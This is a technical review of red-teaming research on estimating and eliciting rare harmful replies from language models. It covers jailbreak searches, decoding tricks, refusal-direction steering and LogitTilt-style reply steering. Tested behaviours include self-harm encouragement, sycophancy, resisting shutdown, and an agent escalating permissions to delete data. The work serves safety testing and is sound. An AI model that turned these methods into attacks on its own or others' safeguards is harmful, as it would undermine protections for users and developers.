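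How early harm appears depends on the kind of reply. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes the training data for a classifier that screens replies. In one collection, only 2.2 per cent of 144,721 unsafe replies contained any safe text before the harm, because the models that wrote them tended to start answering at once. In a second collection, half of the replies turn harmful partway through. An eight-token tree would catch most replies that are harmful from the start but could easily miss those that turn harmful later.

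A judge may also base its label mainly on the request. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) gave safety classifiers only the beginning of each reply. With the first 30 per cent, they reached 85 to 95 per cent of their performance on full replies, but 30 per cent of a 300-token reply is 90 tokens, far more than eight. With no reply, they scored 0.53 to 0.54 on a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for full replies. They could therefore get most of that score from the request alone. A judge that reads a dangerous request followed by a few neutral words might likewise label the pair harmful because of the request.

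The 0.211 for Mistral is therefore best taken as a rough probability that the model starts to comply. As an estimate of the failure probability, it could be too low, because the cap discards branches, or too high, because some flagged openings don't lead to harmful replies. The problem is worse for models that reason before they answer, since their first eight tokens may all belong to the reasoning. This may be why selecting by the tree score hurt results the most on the DeepSeek model, which is a reasoning model.

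### Bounds for complete replies

A lower bound on the probability that a complete reply is harmful needs one more assumption. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) assume that once a reply has become harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. The full probability of each harmful branch then counts toward the total, so the branches found so far always give a valid lower bound. The assumption fails if the judge flags "Sure, here is" as harmful but reverses that verdict when the model goes on to refuse.

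Ordinary sampling gives a lower bound of zero on the probability of a harmful reply until one turns up. Nazeri and colleagues therefore steer the model towards harmful branches, using a direction in its internal activity that separates examples of harmful and harmless replies. They then add up the probabilities that the unsteered model gives to the branches they find. A poor direction makes the bound loose, but it is still correct.

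In *BEAVER* (2025), Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds on the probability of failure. Their program always extends the most likely unfinished reply and checks complete replies against a fixed rule. The lower bound is the total probability of confirmed failures, and the upper bound adds the probability of everything unresolved. They discard unlikely tokens, as Kapoor and colleagues do, but keep the discarded probability in the calculation so that a tester can see how much remains unknown.

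They tested five open models with up to 70 billion parameters on replies of up to 32 tokens, and called a prompt risky if they could prove a failure probability above 10 per cent. On a test of toxic language with Gemma 3 12B, they proved this for 281 of 300 prompts, compared with 52 using a sampling method with the same budget. The average lower and upper bounds on that model's failure probability were 0.68 and 0.97. The advantage over sampling was much smaller on insecure code, where they identified about 1.2 times as many risky prompts across the five models and many prompts remained undecided.

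Models often fail on these prompts. When a model nearly always refuses, a search that extends the most likely replies first uses much of its budget on different wordings of the refusal. The tree also grows very quickly as replies get longer. Much rarer failures require other methods, such as importance sampling.

For reasoning models, Wadhwa and colleagues sample the reasoning first and then compute bounds only for the answer that follows. When the code drafted in the reasoning was secure, the final answer was still provably risky in 22 per cent of cases for one model and 49 per cent for another, and a tester who read only the reasoning would have missed these cases.

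### Searching for one harmful reply

A tester may not need the total, since a single harmful reply is enough to prove that a failure exists. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, define the jailbreak oracle problem: given a model, a prompt, a decoding setting and a judge, is there a harmful reply whose probability exceeds a threshold? The threshold has to fall with length, because every long reply is improbable. They set it at

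$$\tau(n) = \varepsilon \cdot \mathcal{L}_n$$

where $\mathcal{L}_n$ is the average probability of the first $n$ tokens of an ordinary reply, which they estimate from harmless requests.

The program Boa first draws ten replies in the usual way. If none is harmful, it searches the tree of possible replies, extending the most promising beginning first. To score a beginning, it generates several continuations of up to 200 tokens and averages a judge's ratings of them. For the first 20 tokens, Boa chooses at random among the tokens that the decoding setting and threshold allow, ignoring their probabilities, because the most likely openings are refusals. After that, it follows the model's probabilities to keep the text coherent. It gives refusals a low priority but doesn't discard them, since models sometimes refuse and then comply.

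Lin and colleagues gave Boa ten minutes for each of 128 harmful prompts, with $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$. They compared it with plain sampling that processed the same number of tokens:

| Target model | Plain sampling | Boa |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.9% | 7.0% |

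The search roughly doubled the number of prompts that drew harmful replies from Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 7B, but it added little on Vicuna, Gemma and Llama 3.1 70B. It also found failures in prompts that attacks had already prepared. For prompts from Tree of Attacks with Pruning, Boa raised the success rate on Qwen 3 to 46.9 per cent, from 13.3 per cent with greedy decoding.

Lin and colleagues compare $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ to a failure that appears once in 10,000 generations, which is misleading for long replies. If tokens had a typical probability of 0.8, an ordinary 200-token reply would have a probability of about 10⁻²⁰, and a harmful one could pass the threshold with a probability of only 10⁻²⁴. The total probability of a harmful reply could still be substantial, because many similar wordings might also be harmful. Boa's result doesn't show whether that total is large or small. A model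 could also have thousands of harmful replies that each fall just below the threshold, and Boa would correctly report none.

Failing to find a harmful reply is also weak evidence of safety, because the search ran out of time on 41 per cent of prompts for Llama 3.1 70B and 70 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. Lin and colleagues describe Boa as "a falsification tool". They chose its judge partly because it gave the highest discovery rate in a trial on Llama 2, 70 per cent against 35 per cent for a simple word filter, but a higher rate could mean either better guidance or more false alarms.

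Decoding settings mattered more than the search. On Llama 3.1 8B, Boa found harmful replies to 24 per cent of prompts with the default settings and to over 90 per cent with top-k sampling, even with $k$ as low as 5. When the model is almost certain to refuse, top-p sampling leaves only the refusal tokens, whereas top-k always keeps $k$ tokens, however improbable. Lin and colleagues identified 30 prompts for which Boa found no harmful reply under the default settings but did find one under every alternative they tried.

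### Sampling replies that differ from one another

Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, observe that most samples from a safety-trained model are near-copies of the same refusal. They have the model generate the first 64 tokens of 1,024 replies and keep a smaller set that is both fluent and varied. They then extend these and prune again until 16 or 64 complete replies remain. They measure fluency by average token probability and variety by the distance between the model's internal representations of the replies. Because they prune without a judge, the method can keep failures that a judge would not have recognised as promising. As designed, it needs white-box access.

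Across four models and four sets of requests, at least one of 16 replies chosen this way was harmful for 83 per cent of requests on average, compared with 45 per cent for 16 ordinary samples. With 64 replies the rates were 96 and 70 per cent. These comparisons favour the method because they count only finished replies, and the method also generates beginnings that it abandons. Including those, the 64-reply version generates as many tokens as about 208 ordinary replies of 512 tokens. A fairer benchmark is 1,024 full replies, and the method reached at least 97 per cent of that success rate in 8 to 29 per cent of the time.

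Varied failures were also more useful for repairing a model. Hajra and colleagues trained a model against failures from each sampling method and attacked it again with 64 ordinary samples. The attack's success rate, initially 75 per cent, was 36 per cent after training on ordinary samples and 24 per cent after training on diverse ones.

Sampling more varied replies helps only if the model gives harmful replies enough probability for sampling to find them. On Qwen3-32B, even 1,024 ordinary samples per request produced a harmful reply to only 56 per cent of requests from one benchmark, and 64 diverse replies did so for 43 per cent. After Hajra and colleagues added a short compliant phrase to each request, 64 replies, whether ordinary or diverse, included a harmful one for at least 99 per cent of requests, compared with 64 per cent for greedy decoding with the same phrase. Adding the phrase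 had moved probability onto harmful replies, so sampling found them easily.

### How success grows with repeated attempts

A prompt with a failure probability of 0.002 has an 86 per cent chance of failing at least once in 1,000 samples. If 100 requests all had that probability, about 86 of them would fail at least once in 1,000 samples each. If one request had a probability of 0.2 and the rest had zero, the average would still be 0.002, but only one request would fail. The number of requests that fail as sampling increases therefore depends on how the failure probability varies between them.

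Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken after many attempts is then approximately

$$1 - \text{ASR}(N) \approx C\,N^{-a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the attack, target model and judge. If $a$ is 0.4, ten times as many attempts cut the unbroken share to about 40 per cent of what it was.

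Predictions of the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, had an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Using each request's observed success rate instead gave an error of 12.0 points, largely because it treats a request that failed 100 times as one that can never succeed. Success rates also grow at different speeds, so the ranking of two attacks can change with more attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters and capitals was at first less successful than a trained attack model but overtook it within 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, their success rates were 93 and 75 per cent respectively.

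Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separates two things that repeated attempts usually mix: the number $N$ of random variants of a prompt and the number $M$ of replies to each. If $p$ is the failure probability of one variant, then

$$\text{ASR}(N, M) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{requests}}\Bigl[\,1 - \bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\text{variants}}\,(1-p)^M\bigr)^N\Bigr]$$

Suppose half of a request's variants have a failure probability of 0.1 and the rest never fail. Sampling one reply to each of ten variants gives a 40 per cent chance of seeing a failure, but sampling ten replies to a single variant gives only 33 per cent, because that variant may be one that never fails. When failures are rare for every variant, the two methods have almost the same chance of finding one.

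Biroli borrows a model from physics in which each request has a fixed barrier to failure and each variant adds a random barrier that is easier to cross at higher temperatures. Five fitted numbers describe how these barriers vary. In this model the exponent $a$ rises slowly with the number of attempts, which agreed with experiments on 400 requests. After fitting the model to at most 100 variants, Biroli predicted the share of requests still unbroken at up to 10,000 variants. On two Qwen models, these predictions were accurate to within a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta distribution.

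Some earlier work reported that success eventually speeds up to an exponential rate. Biroli attributes this to small test sets, where the curve describes only the hardest request once attacks have succeeded on all the others. The experiments used open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, but Biroli also checked the structure with random changes to letters.

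All of these curves count every reply the judge flags, including those it flags by mistake, and more attempts make a false alarm more likely. A judge that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless replies has a 64 per cent chance of flagging at least one in 1,024. Biroli used two judges on the same replies. The first flagged 4.4 per cent of them and the second flagged 0.3 per cent. In a blind check by people, 14 per cent of the replies flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79 per cent for the second. The model extrapolated well with either judge, but with the first it was mostly predicting false alarms.

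## Estimating how often a rare failure occurs

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure with a probability of one in a million would occur about 2,500 times a day. A tester who drew 10,000 replies would have a 99 per cent chance of never seeing it.

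Measuring a low failure rate by counting failures also requires many replies. With $n$ sampled replies and a small failure probability $\mu$, the relative error of the count is about $1/\sqrt{n\mu}$. Measuring a probability of 0.0001 to within 10 per cent therefore takes about a million replies.

### Weighting replies from an altered model

Importance sampling draws replies from a different model, one that fails more often, and corrects for the difference afterwards. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the target model's sequence probability for a reply and $q(y \mid x)$ the altered model's, called the proposal distribution. The judge's label $J$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ leaves the failure probability unchanged:

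$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,J(x,y) = \sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,J(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\bigl[w(y)\,J(x,y)\bigr], \qquad w(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

The last expression is an average over the proposal's replies, so a tester can estimate it by sampling:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(y_i)\,J(x,y_i), \qquad y_i \sim q$$

The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal gives some probability to every failing reply that the target could produce.

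Suppose the target fails with probability 0.0001, the proposal fails with probability 0.2, and every failing reply is 2,000 times as likely under the proposal. About 100 of 500 draws from the proposal will be failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001. Plain sampling would produce an average of 0.05 failures in 500 draws, and would need about 1.25 million draws to be as precise.

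Real proposals do much worse than this because their weights vary. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mu^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here $r$ is the proposal's failure probability, and $\chi^2$ measures how far its mix of failing replies differs from the target's. It is zero when the proposal makes every failing reply more likely by the same factor. Pushing the proposal towards failure raises $r$ but can also raise $\chi^2$. Long replies make this worse, because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. A ratio of 1.05 at every token gives a weight of about 17,000 over 200 tokens.

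### Rare single tokens

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, introduced the problem for language models in a deliberately simple setting. They used models with one, two or four layers. Decoding was greedy, so the randomness came from the prompt. Wu and Hilton drew each prompt token independently, for example according to its frequency in Python code, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token.

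To measure the true rates, the researchers ran about 4.3 billion random prompts for each model and type of prompt. They chose tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Two methods used importance sampling, with prompts that were more likely to produce the chosen token. One of these used token swaps from Greedy Coordinate Gradient. The other two methods fitted a distribution to the model's activations or logits and extrapolated into its tail, without searching for a prompt that produced the token. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and the simpler extrapolation method was barely more accurate than guessing a constant.

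Even so, Wu and Hilton argue for more work on extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find failures to estimate how often they occur. They imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no prompt that produced the token and returned an estimate of zero, while extrapolation from activations tended to overestimate the probability.

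### Harmful replies from a steered model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to whole harmful replies. They first measured how much a greedy test misses by sampling 10,000 replies at temperature 1 to each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, with no jailbreak added.

| Target model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with a harmful reply in 10,000 samples |
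|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many samples, even rare false alarms by the judge could account for many of the requests in the last column. The result for Olmo suggests a false-alarm rate of at most about one in 50,000 on that model's replies, but the rate may be higher on other models' replies.

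To build a proposal, Angell and colleagues averaged the target's internal activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones. The difference between the averages gives a direction associated with refusal. Removing part of this direction at every layer, a form of activation steering, makes the model refuse less. They then keep the proposal close to the target in two ways:

- *Mixing* blends the steered model's token probabilities with the target's. If the target's share is $\alpha$, the ratio at any one token cannot exceed $1/\alpha$.
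- *Switching* lets the steered model write the first few tokens and the target write the rest. The ratios for the target's own tokens are exactly one, so the weight depends only on the opening.

Switching suits refusals well, since the steered model only has to get past the opening, and the target then continues as it normally would.

Angell and colleagues still have to choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point. The ideal proposal would produce only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the target, but nobody can sample from it directly. Instead, they sample replies to a tenth of the requests under many random settings. They weight each harmful reply by how likely it is under the target, then choose the setting that makes the weighted replies most probable and use it for all the requests.

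With 1,000 samples per request, most importance sampling estimates agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues report an overall saving of 10 to 20 times, and say 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around 0.0001. They also tested sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and helped most with sycophancy, which was rarer than hallucination.

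However, the check is weakest for very rare failures, where the method would be most useful. A failure with a probability of 0.0001 appears on average once in ten thousand samples, and the comparison left out requests for which plain sampling had found no failures. One of the estimates for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too small to confirm with any feasible amount of plain sampling. The method also needs white-box access, and the experiments covered only single questions to models that do not reason before answering.

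### When the proposal fails in different ways

The most serious errors occur when the proposal rarely produces some of the target's failures. Suppose the target gives harmful instructions in two styles, as a list or as a story, each with probability 0.00005. The proposal writes harmful lists with probability 0.2 but harmful stories with probability only 0.00001. In 500 draws, a tester would see about 100 harmful lists and almost certainly no harmful stories. Each list has a weight of 0.00025, so the tester would estimate a failure rate of about 0.00005, half the true rate.

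About one run in 200 would also contain a story, whose weight of 5 would add 0.01 to the estimate and make it about a hundred times too high. The estimates average to the correct value over many runs, but hardly any single estimate is correct. In the other 199 runs, all the weights are equal, so the tester sees no sign of a problem. Yang and colleagues similarly point out that, when training a proposal, a tester cannot tell from the weights seen so far whether the proposal covers the failures still missing from the sample.

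*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates how often models still err on nearly solved benchmarks, limits the size of the weights by mixing the original distribution into the proposal. If a tenth of all draws come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed ten. This prevents a single draw from causing an enormous error, but it does little to find failures that the proposal misses. Angell and colleagues mix token by token, which gives much weaker protection for long replies because the per-token limits multiply.

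Liu and colleagues tested what happens when the definition of failure changes after sampling. They scored the toxicity of stories from a small story-writing model, then lowered the threshold for counting a story as toxic. The true probability of a toxic story rose from 0.000044 to 0.00029. The method of Angell and colleagues had been 3 per cent off under the old definition. Reusing its original samples under the new definition gave an estimate that was 58 per cent too low, because its proposal had concentrated on the most toxic stories. A developer who broadens a safety policy would therefore need a new proposal and new samples.

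Their alternative, Weighted Ensemble, samples only from the target model. It writes many replies in parallel and stops at intervals to group the unfinished ones, at first by the model's internal representations and later by toxicity score. It then copies replies in groups that have few and removes some from crowded groups, keeping each group's total probability the same. This lets it explore unusual beginnings without changing how the model writes. Under the broader definition, its errors ranged from 1 to 14 per cent, depending on how it grouped the replies.

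For three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, the best version of Weighted Ensemble had errors of 14 to 26 per cent, compared with 31 to 129 per cent for Angell and colleagues' method. But the steered proposals in this test were poor. In the disinformation category, 2.3 per cent of the proposal's replies were harmful, compared with 2.6 per cent of the target's. The comparison therefore mostly shows how badly importance sampling performs when steering doesn't make failures more common.

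Yang and colleagues train the proposal's weights instead of steering its activations. They reward the proposal according to a score that tends to rise with the failure, and penalise it for departing from the target. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, for example, the score might increase with any delete command. They can therefore start training before anyone has seen the failure, whereas Angell and colleagues need some harmful replies to choose their proposal.

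They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently. The method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting training, at estimating how often particular tokens appeared when the probability was between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹. But on GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, typically 5 per cent of estimates for events below 10⁻⁷ were off by more than a factor of 16. The largest model tested had 2.6 billion parameters, and a particular token is a much simpler target than a harmful answer.

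A search can also fail even when its score is good. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes editing a reply repeatedly and accepting or rejecting each edit. When Yang and colleagues tried this on events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, the method found none of them.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Logit Path Extrapolation, a method from May 2026, avoids weights altogether. It uses the target and a less safe copy, and blends their logits at each token:

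$$z_\alpha = \alpha\,z_{\text{target}} + (1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{unsafe}}$$

The blend is the target at $\alpha = 1$ and the unsafe copy at $\alpha = 0$. The program starts near the target and lowers $\alpha$ in steps of 0.05, sampling ten replies at each step, until at least half of them comply with the harmful request. It then raises $\alpha$ again, sampling up to 100 replies per step, until none comply. Finally, it fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extends it to $\alpha = 1$. If the rate were 0.1 at $\alpha = 0.6$ and 0.01 at $\alpha = 0.7$, the line would give an estimated rate of 0.00001 at the target.

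The published test of Logit Path Extrapolation used Qwen 3 4B, a copy of that model with the refusal direction removed, and prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. None of the prompts had produced a compliant reply in 100 samples. The task was to distinguish prompts that would produce at least one compliant reply in 100,000 samples from those that would produce none. Logit Path Extrapolation did this as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many replies.

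This measures how well the method ranks prompts, not how accurate its probabilities are. The method also beat importance sampling. In that comparison, however, importance sampling used the unsafe copy as its proposal, without the steering strength, mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues tune.

The straight line was observed in one 4-billion-parameter model, and no theory guarantees it. It can also fail for the same reason as importance sampling. Suppose one kind of failure falls from a probability of 0.1 in the unsafe copy to 10⁻⁷ in the target, while another stays at 10⁻⁵ in both. The first kind would dominate the samples, so the line would give an estimate of about 10⁻⁷, which is about a hundred times lower than the target's true rate.

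### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A developer also needs to know what will happen when users send many more queries than the tests contained. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with the failure probability of each test query and forecast how high the largest one will be in a bigger set. They transform each probability $p_i$ into a score, $\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the share of queries above a high score $\psi$ should follow

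$$\log P(\psi_i > \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

If $Q(n)$ is the failure probability that one query in $n$ exceeds, this becomes

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}, \qquad k = -\frac{1}{a}, \quad C = e^{b/a}$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores. Suppose one query in 100 exceeds a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 exceeds 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in rarity, one query in 10,000 will exceed about 0.002 and one in 100,000 about 0.017.

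Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the fitted tail with a simpler log-normal curve fitted to all the scores. Their average errors, in powers of ten, were:

| Forecast | Fitted tail | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability among the new queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
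| Share of queries above a given failure probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72 per cent of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the fitted tail underestimated only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the log-normal curve.

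Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword in place of the failure probability, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled complete replies and counted those containing a keyword that indicated failure. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the failures were common enough to appear in a few hundred samples. They suggest importance sampling as a way to obtain the probabilities with less compute, and Angell and colleagues later provided such a method.

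Angell and colleagues also made forecasts for unseen queries, but without fitting a curve. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test queries with a failure probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries has a failure probability above $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. They had another language model, Grok-3, write 25 versions of each of 309 requests. Estimates from a random 30 per cent of these versions predicted the risk in the other 70 per cent well. However, for nearly all the "unseen" versions, the test set contained other versions of the same request.

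Both approaches assume that future queries resemble the test queries. Attackers who adapt to the model will break that assumption, and Jones and colleagues did not test it. Their forecasts also extended over at most three orders of magnitude, while forecasts for a popular service would need to cover several more.

### Estimating rates from replies alone

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs only text access to the target model. Like Wu and Hilton's work, it estimates how often random prompts cause a failure. A program draws 200 random numbers and uses the token representations of a small open model, called the surrogate, to convert them into a 40-token prompt. Because the program controls how it draws the numbers, it can calculate the failure rate without knowing any of the target's probabilities.

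The method reaches rare failures through a series of easier steps. For overlong replies, it works as follows:

1. Send 1,000 random prompts and rank the replies by length.
2. Keep the longest tenth, and take the length that separates them from the rest as a threshold.
3. Make small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts, and keep only changes whose replies still exceed the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
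4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the replies exceed the length that counts as a failure.

Each completed level multiplies the estimate by 0.1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the prompts at the last level led to replies of at least 20,000 tokens, so the estimated rate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 0.0003. The procedure took 3,700 queries. Plain sampling would have produced about one such reply on average in that many queries. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort, the estimate was 0.013.

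These estimated failure rates depend heavily on the surrogate. The estimated rate of overlong replies from GPT-OSS-20B was 0.31 when the model served as its own surrogate and 0.018 when a small Qwen model did. Across all the tests, changing the surrogate changed estimates by up to a factor of a hundred. Eshra and colleagues therefore use the rates to compare models on the same prompts, and warn against treating them as failure rates in real use.

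RareTrap was tested only on overlong and repetitive replies, which vary in severity. For harmful requests, it would need a judge that could tell a near miss from a firm refusal.

### Using estimates to choose what to test

Testers can use even a rough estimate to find the prompts most likely to fail. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could change a request's failure probability by several powers of ten. Phi-4's estimated failure probability was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ for one request about spreading xenophobia, but 0.19 for one of the 25 rewrites.

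They then checked the ranking by plain sampling. For 100 requests, they drew 100 replies to the original wording and 100 to the rewrite with the highest estimate.

| Target model | Requests broken with original wording | Requests broken with top-ranked rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

These gains show that the estimates lead to real failures, but they don't account for the replies generated during the search. With 500 importance samples for each of 25 rewrites, a tester would generate 12,500 replies per request before drawing the final 100. With the same number of replies, the tester could instead draw 500 plain samples for each rewrite and find most of the rewrites that are as harmful as these. Importance sampling has a clearer advantage when even the best rewrite fails less than about once in a thousand replies.

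Forecasts can also help a tester decide how to spend a budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between many queries written by a cheap model and fewer written by an expensive one. They chose the option with the higher failure probability 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always making the more common choice. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 per cent of the time.

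## Drawing out examples of rare failures

Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, consider examples of failures more useful than estimated rates because a developer with a transcript can see what led up to the failure, train the model against it, or improve a monitor that screens replies. An estimate that a model encourages self-harm once in 50,000 conversations doesn't show what sets it off.

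An example of a failure should be one that could plausibly occur in use. Every reply has some probability, so it isn't enough to show that a bad reply is possible. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, object that prompt optimisation finds strings that real users are unlikely to type. Steering the reply can instead produce text that the model would almost never write, even when the prompt is ordinary.

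### Combining two distributions from one model

BLOOM-WILT extends Bloom, an open-source auditing tool. Given a short description of a behaviour, Bloom has an auditor model invent scenarios, talk to the target model in each one, and rate the transcripts from 0 to 10. It samples the target's replies in the ordinary way, so it seldom sees a rare behaviour. LogitTilt, the part of BLOOM-WILT that changes the sampling, does the following for every token:

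1. Compute the target's normal distribution over the next token, $p_{\text{normal}}$, given the conversation and the reply so far.
2. Compute a second distribution, $p_{\text{prompted}}$, from the same weights, this time with a system prompt that tells the model to show the behaviour and a short opening phrase that makes a refusal less likely. Neither of them appears in the transcript.
3. Remove every token that has a probability below 0.0001 in the normal distribution.
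4. For each remaining token $v$, add the two log-probabilities, with a weight $\beta$ on the second, and sample from the softmax of the results:

$$z_v = \log p_{\text{normal}}(v) + \beta\,\log p_{\text{prompted}}(v)$$

Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, so a token does well only if both distributions give it a reasonable share. One of the behaviours that Skapars and Manino tested is bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations, a harmless quirk that ChatGPT once had. Suppose a user asks why bread browns, and the reply has reached "The reactions work like a". With made-up numbers, and leaving out all other tokens:

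| Next token | Normal | Prompted to mention goblins | Combined, β = 1 | Combined, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "chain" | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| "team" | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| "goblin" | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| "hobgoblin" | 0.00005 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The floor removes "hobgoblin" even though the prompt makes it more likely. Without the floor, "hobgoblin" would appear about ten times as often as normal at $\beta = 2$.

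LogitTilt needs no training or access to weights, but it needs the target's next-token distribution at every step, so text-only access is not enough. The full method, WILT, also adapts the inputs. The auditor model sees its earlier conversations and their ratings, then revises its strategy before the next attempt.

### Steering the reply or searching for a prompt

Skapars and Manino compared several ways of extending Bloom on the task of getting Qwen3.5-4B to encourage self-harm in three-turn conversations. They used 100 scenarios and gave each method about the same computing time, except for the single attempt in the first row.

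| Method | What it changes | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom, one attempt | Nothing | 23.5% |
| Bloom, best of eight attempts | Nothing | 51.0% |
| BEAST-in | Adds a suffix to the auditor's message | 31.7% |
| FLRT | Adds, deletes and swaps tokens in the message | 33.5% |
| G-PAIR | Revises the auditor's strategy | 66.2% |
| BEAST-out | Searches over replies, guided by a judge | 51.3% |
| TokenBias | Boosts a fixed set of related words in the reply | 64.7% |
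| LogitTilt | Steers the reply | 99.5% |
| WILT | Revises the strategy and steers the reply | 100.0% |

The percentages are average ratings, not failure rates, so 50 per cent could mean a rating of five in every scenario or ten in half of them. Anthropic, which released Bloom, instead reports the share of transcripts rated seven or higher.

BEAST-in and FLRT use the target's probabilities to choose between messages, much like the searches for a fixed reply, and both did worse than eight plain attempts. Both ran briefly and without gradients, so these results are stronger evidence against short searches over the input than against long ones. G-PAIR, which learns only from the judge's ratings, did better than either.

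Skapars and Manino then ran WILT on four models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and eight behaviours, including political bias, dangerous medical advice and resisting shutdown. WILT beat the best-of-eight baseline in 30 of the 32 model-behaviour combinations. On three behaviours, Qwen3.5-4B seemed more than 30 points safer than Llama-3.2-3B under plain Bloom, but the two were equally unsafe under WILT.

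Gemma-4-E4B was the most resistant model. No method raised its self-harm rating above 50 per cent, possibly because it sometimes refuses even when the system prompt tells it to show the behaviour, which leaves LogitTilt little to steer towards. In tests of three behaviours on this model, steering the reply still led by 12 to 36 points, but mostly by accepting replies that were slightly less likely under the unmodified model than the baseline's.

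### Whether a steered reply is the model's own

The argument for treating these transcripts as the target's own behaviour depends on the probability that the unmodified target assigns to each token. For self-harm on Qwen3.5-4B, this probability averaged 54.4 per cent for LogitTilt's replies and 51.1 per cent for the best of eight plain attempts, so the steered replies were more natural by this measure.

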